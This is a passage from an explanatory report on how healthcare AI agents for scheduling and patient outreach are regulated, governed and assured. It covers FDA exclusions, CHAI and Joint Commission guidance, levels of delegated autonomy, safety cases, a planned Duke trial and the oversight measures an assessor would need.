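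There is a good case for regulating operational software lightly. Clinics have used scheduling programs for decades, and FDA had never treated most of them as devices even before Congress acted. Regulators don't approve a receptionist's judgment about which slot to offer, either. If every reminder tool needed clearance, and every significant change needed another submission, many clinics would keep relying on overworked staff, and patients would keep missing referrals and follow-up calls. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency to exclude software that doesn't meet the statutory definition from its new framework, and warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that sell such software, but it is right that delay is a risk.

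Light regulation also affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on FDA matters, told MedTech Dive that many companies are concentrating on administrative tools until the agency clarifies its requirements. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The law may therefore be leading companies to build agents for the work that gets the least outside examination.

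The objection is that administrative functions can still have major effects. All of the phone agent's unregulated functions affect who gets seen and when. Yang and colleagues would exempt administrative automation from their governance framework only if it had no plausible effect on clinical decisions, communication with patients, safety, equity or professional accountability. A reminder call would not be exempt, because it communicates with a patient. Their framework is an untested proposal, but it would put nearly all of the phone agent's work under some form of governance. Hospitals also want tighter rules in one related area. In August, the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked FDA to stop allowing unregulated wellness apps to recommend when users should seek care from a health professional.

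American law requires FDA to publish a report on the risks and benefits of excluded software every two years, and in July the agency asked the public for evidence on matters including escalation pathways and overreliance, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). It allowed about a month for replies. A report based partly on voluntary comments is unlikely to include patients who missed an appointment because an agent never saved the booking.

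A duty to report serious harm would suit many of these failures better than clearance before sale, because they come from an outdated address, a full inbox or a badly chosen setting at one hospital. Vendors could sell booking agents without approval but would have to tell a regulator when a failure injured someone, and the regulator could look for the same fault at other clinics. The regulator would also need the power to inspect logs, because reports would miss harm that nobody noticed. The 149 adverse events at Spokane came to light because the Department of Veterans Affairs has an inspector general with access to its records, and a private clinic that buys a booking agent has no equivalent.

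## How healthcare AI assurance treats bounded autonomy

A clinic that buys a booking agent may never deal with a regulator about it, but the clinic and its patients still need grounds to trust the agent. Assurance is the work of giving hospitals, auditors and the public those grounds. Most assurance in American healthcare is voluntary, and much of the guidance assumes that an AI tool produces a score or a draft for a person to act on.

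### The Joint Commission and CHAI

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI, brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Their joint guidance came out on September 17, 2025, according to CHAI (2025). Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

1. Policies and a governance structure, with regular reports to the board
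2. Patient privacy, and telling patients when AI directly affects their care
3. Data security and limits on what vendors may do with data
4. Ongoing monitoring of quality
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events to an independent organisation
6. Assessment of risk and bias
7. Education and training for staff

The guidance's definition of health AI tools includes scheduling, patient communication and prior authorization, so a hospital that follows it can't leave out its booking agent. But the guidance never mentions agents and has no advice on which actions software may take alone.

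Operational uses get lighter checks. Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to begin by asking how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly, but their advice then depends mostly on the first question. They say hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often, and can check periodically those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". The software that lost 11,000 orders in Spokane made no clinical decisions, but the second question would put it among the tools that need closer checks.

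The element on bias suits operational harm better because it specifically includes risks that limit access to care, such as an algorithm that passes over sicker patients when assigning extra help, or a scheduler that makes one group wait longer. The element on reporting is weaker. Confidentiality may make hospitals more candid, but a clinic can't report that its agent failed to save a booking if it doesn't know about the failure.

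In 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* explains that the programme doesn't validate individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a health network on July 29. Patients there can reasonably infer that the network has a process for checking its AI tools, but not that anyone outside the network has tested whether a particular agent books the right visits.

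### Guidance written for agents

One of the guides that CHAI (2025) released in December covers prior authorization, an operational use. Seven months later, CHAI (2026) announced a best practice guide and a testing framework for agents. CHAI's *Agentic AI* limits the framework to systems such as agents that use tools over several steps or carry out workflow actions, and excludes basic chatbots that don't act on other systems. Voice scheduling is one of its five use cases, but CHAI doesn't set a lighter standard for operational agents.

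Two of the guide's rules would directly affect a supervisory harness. In voice calls, a clinical warning sign must always lead to escalation, and nobody may optimise that rule away, so a vendor couldn't loosen it to save staff time. The man who mentions chest tightness during a reminder call would reach a person if the software recognised the symptom.

The other rule requires an authenticated person to attest to an agent's output before it enters the electronic health record. Many hospitals keep the appointment schedule in the same system, so on a strict reading a person would have to approve every booking. CHAI probably doesn't intend this, since its description of voice scheduling has the agent booking visits under operational rules. A hospital would still have to decide whether the rule covers bookings before writing it into code.

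CHAI also suggests that developers choose safety measures by asking clinicians how they would supervise a member of staff doing the same task, then considering what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't. For example, a new clerk who is unsure whether a visit can wait will usually ask someone, but an agent may carry on without asking. CHAI adds that many workflows don't need an agent and would work better as fixed, validated routines.

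*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter written for leaders of academic medical centres, argues more directly against treating administrative agents as low-risk. When an agent submits a prior authorization request by itself, a mistake reaches the insurer's system before anyone at the hospital sees it. The chapter makes human review optional for low-risk requests but requires the hospital to have a kill switch and to test both it and the manual fallback. It accepts review after the fact only when staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to review one by one, and monitoring can catch anomalies before they cause harm. Appointment texts are numerous enough to qualify, but staff can't readily reverse them once they are sent.

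It isn't clear how many agents would need these controls today. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users, describes healthcare agents as working under near-total human oversight, despite what their sellers promise. But one health system in CHAI's discussions found about three agents built with approved low-code tools for every use case that had passed formal review. Staff can't apply this guidance to agents that the governance committee doesn't know about.

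### Five levels of authority

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes sorting AI actions into five levels by who authorises them. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published this viewpoint in November 2026. The examples here, about a patient who needs a heart failure follow-up, are illustrations.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software shows a nurse the date of the next visit |
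| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends an earlier date |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the change, and the nurse approves it before it takes effect |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It moves the visit itself, within limits set in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's follow-up over time and adapts the plan |

A level applies to one action for one task in a particular workflow, so the same agent can work at several levels. At A2, unlike A1, the software prepares actions that a computer could execute, but a person must still give explicit, informed authorisation for that specific case before anything happens. The more important boundary is between A2 and A3. At A3, actions run without anyone approving the individual case at the time, so A3 is bounded autonomy.

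Review with default, the middle route in Singh and colleagues' design, lets a drug change run when the timer expires. Under this test, that is an A3 action because silence isn't explicit authorisation. A doctor who approves 60 notices without reading them may not meet the A2 standard either, because the approvals aren't informed. In Utah, Doctronic's renewals would move from A2 to A3 at the start of phase 2, even though physicians would still check every one afterwards.

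Singh and colleagues sort actions by content, as do Thongprayoon and colleagues. The two ways of sorting often disagree:

| Action | By content | By authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a reminder | Operational | A3 |
| A nurse approves the agent's proposed appointment | Operational | A2 |
| The agent advises a doctor to raise a dose | Clinical | A1 |
| The dose goes up because the doctor didn't answer | Clinical | A3 |

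A hospital that sorts actions only by content can truthfully tell its board that clinical actions go to people, while thousands of operational actions run without approval. Sorting by authority identifies those operational actions but doesn't rank them by risk. A reminder for a yearly check and a three-week postponement after heart failure are both A3, although the second could put someone back in hospital.

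A hospital therefore needs to consider consequences separately from autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review of AI at clinical trial sites, treats autonomy and impact as two axes and sets the amount of oversight by their combination. It notes that writing an internal administrative summary and explaining consent to a trial participant can involve equal autonomy but very different stakes. So the label "operational" is at most a first guess at the impact of an agent's action.

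Liu and Liu propose that hospitals keep two documents. An automation scope of practice records what the software may do and under what conditions, an idea that Pan and colleagues also use. An autonomy safety case connects that authority to evidence from the deployment and states the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital should withhold, reduce or suspend the authority. Liu and Liu don't treat A3 as a goal, and they accept that some uses should stay at A1 or A2.

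The viewpoint concerns clinical decision support, so it may not cover an agent that only makes bookings, though the same question about authorisation can be asked of such an agent. Nobody has tested whether two assessors would assign the same level to the same action. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places its critical transition between giving advice and carrying out delegated actions, which suggests the boundary is a natural one. That framework is also conceptual, so it offers no evidence that the boundary predicts harm.

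### A safety case for an appointment agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railways and nuclear plants have used them for decades. In the 1990s, Tim Kelly at the University of York developed a widely used notation for drawing safety cases. It shows how a main claim divides into smaller ones until evidence supports each directly. York researchers later published AMLAS, a six-stage method for building such an argument about a machine-learning component, from defining its safety role to deploying it.

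In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues, from Imperial College London and York, tried the approach on the AI Clinician, software that recommends fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazards and compared the software's choices with doctors' choices in stored intensive care records. The software made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors on three of the four, with no significant difference on the other. They then retrained it with safety constraints built into its reward, and it became safer with no loss of measured performance. A clinic can just as well start by listing specific ways a booking agent could hurt a patient.

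In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, York researchers Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose that AI decide a defined subset of cases by itself and support clinicians in others. A safety case for such a system has to justify the criteria for delegation as well as the AI's accuracy, because poor criteria can give even an accurate model cases it shouldn't decide alone.

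England already requires safety cases for much of its health software. The standard DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Each must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case report. These duties don't depend on whether the software is a medical device, so appointment software used in patient care will generally need a safety case. The standards' guidance rates all hazards, including administrative ones, on the same grid of severity and likelihood. A hazard that could kill one patient rates 3 out of 5 even at low likelihood, and the organisation may accept it only if reducing the risk further is impractical.

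A safety case for an agent that moves follow-up visits might begin with this claim: "At this clinic, version 3 of the agent can move adults' routine follow-up visits without individual approval, and causes no more harm than the booking staff." The argument is that patients could be harmed in five main ways and that the clinic has controlled each one. The evidence below is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
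|---|---|---|
| The agent can't move a visit past the clinician's latest date | The harness blocked all 10,000 late requests in a test | Some visits have no latest date, or the wrong one |
| It recognises symptoms that callers mention | It missed 6 of 500 in recorded calls | The recordings include few callers with strong accents |
| Escalated callers reach a person in time | Timed drills on every shift | Staff knew that the drills were coming |
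| Every agreed change reaches the schedule | A nightly comparison of call transcripts with saved bookings | The comparison software can also misread a call |
| Staff can stop the agent and take over | A stop test every three months | Nobody has tried it on the busiest day |

The second row shows why doubts should be quantified where possible. Six misses in 500 is a miss rate of 1.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. In Hippocratic AI's data, patients mention a symptom in about 27 of every 1,000 scheduling calls. If a clinic handles 1,000 of these calls a day, the agent would overlook a symptom about once every three days, or about twice every three days at the upper bound. Most of the missed symptoms would be minor, but the clinic would need a reason to believe that.

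The main claim compares the agent with the booking staff, and the table contains no evidence about the staff. Receptionists might miss more symptoms than the agent, especially when the phones are busy, but the clinic can't support the claim as written until it measures this. It could record a sample of staff calls, with permission, and have the same nurses judge both sets, perhaps from transcripts, without knowing which calls the agent handled.

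The vendor can supply much of the evidence for the first two rows, but the clinic has to supply the rest. A vendor's safety case can't establish, for example, that a nurse at this clinic will pick up an escalated call on a Sunday. The English standards divide responsibilities between maker and deployer in roughly the same way.

A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who think of scheduling as harmless could easily make the same mistake. One remedy is to have someone outside the project look for reasons why the draft's safety claim is false, and to let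 that person delay the launch.

### The planned trial at Duke

The best evidence for a safety case would come from a controlled trial in live care. The team behind *ClinGuard* plans one at Duke Health, but it was still a proposal when they published the design in October 2026. It is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital unit starts with usual care and switches to the new system at a randomly assigned time. With three units, a schedule might look like this:

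| Unit | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual care | Shadow mode | Human approval | Human approval | Human approval |
| B | Usual care | Usual care | Shadow mode | Human approval | Human approval |
| C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Shadow mode | Human approval |

The design lets every unit eventually use the system, which helps with recruitment, but later periods contain more of the new system and may differ in other ways too. Nursing homes might have more free beds in the spring, for example. The analysis therefore has to compare units within the same period. If the average wait for a placement falls from 3.0 to 2.5 days in unit A, while it falls by 0.3 days in units that haven't switched, the estimated effect is

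(2.5 − 3.0) − (−0.3) = −0.2 days

A simple before-and-after study would have attributed the full half day to the system. A real analysis would combine many such comparisons and account for the tendency of patients in the same unit to have similar waits.

The primary outcomes are the time to complete a nursing-home placement and the rate at which staff or software have to redo transactions. The Duke team will also count safety blocks and near misses, and compare results by language, insurance, site and unit. Measuring hospital readmissions from the nursing home would also be useful, because a referral can be fast and need no rework but still send a patient to a facility that can't care for them.

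A safety and operations board would oversee preset triggers for downgrading the system or shutting it off. The trial's description gives no figures for these triggers. A usable trigger might be two packets sent to the wrong facility within a week, which would return a unit to shadow mode.

The trial would test A2 rather than bounded autonomy, but it could still produce useful evidence about A3. Whenever a case manager rejects an action the harness approved, the team learns of an error that would have gone through without review. The count of these rejections would give only a minimum for the number of such errors, since case managers will miss some too.

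### What an assessor would need to measure

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* contains the most detailed public list of measures for healthcare agents. It divides escalations into those that policy requires, those the agent makes for good safety reasons, and rescues, in which staff take over a task the agent should have handled. Only rescues count as failures, so a vendor can't improve its score by keeping risky cases away from staff. The framework also has measures for tasks the agent omitted, tasks it completed without breaking any rule, and planted errors that reviewers accepted.

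Most of the measures have no pass mark for healthcare. CHAI notes that the cited study doesn't support the suggested limits of 5% and 8% for abandoned calls. Its list has no measure of how long a person takes to respond to an escalation. One version of the accompanying grid, CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework*, marks 32 gaps in coverage and has no measures specific to context and handoffs, which include how an agent passes a case to a person.

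An assessor deciding whether a booking or outreach agent deserves A3 permissions would need at least these:

| Measure | How to count it | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly executed actions | Share of unreviewed actions that an independent reviewer judges wrong | Apparently none from live use; tests on stored or simulated cases |
| Missed escalations | Share of cases needing a person that the agent didn't escalate | Utah: about 10% to 25%, depending on the definition |
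| Needless escalations | Share of escalations that could safely have run | Utah: about 31% |
| Time to human response | Median, slowest 5%, and share past the deadline | Apparently none |
| Errors caught on review | Share of planted errors that reviewers stop | About a third in a simulation with doctors |
| Omissions | Share of due tasks that the agent never started or finished | Simulations only |
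| Results by patient group | All of the above by language, race, age and insurance | Apparently none from a live agent |
| Effects on patients | Missed care and hospital stays, against a comparison group | None; the Duke trial would measure delays |

Hippocratic AI also reports its own count of escalation errors in live calls. Otherwise, health systems and vendors mostly publish volumes and savings, which are useful for financial decisions but provide no evidence about errors.

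Average response times can hide long delays. If staff answer 95% of escalations in ten minutes and the other 5% in two days, the median is ten minutes and the mean is about two and a half hours. Neither figure shows the two-day waits, so the assessor needs the share of escalations that missed the deadline.

Missed escalations take the most work to measure, because someone has to look through the actions that nobody reviewed. If a harness lets 1,600 actions run each day and 20 of them should have gone to a person, a daily random sample of 50 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 20. At three minutes per action, reviewing the sample would take two and a half hours a day, and the hospital would need about 80 days to find 50 missed cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 28%. Extra samples of cases near the cutoff would find some kinds of error sooner, but the hospital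 would still need the random sample, because an agent can be confidently wrong about cases far from the cutoff.

A hospital can do this only if it has the logs and call recordings, which the vendor usually holds. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask during procurement how a vendor tested its product and to discuss who is responsible for monitoring it. A hospital could use the same negotiation to secure access to every log entry, advance notice of model changes, and the right to plant test cases, since it will have much less bargaining power once the agent is answering its phones.
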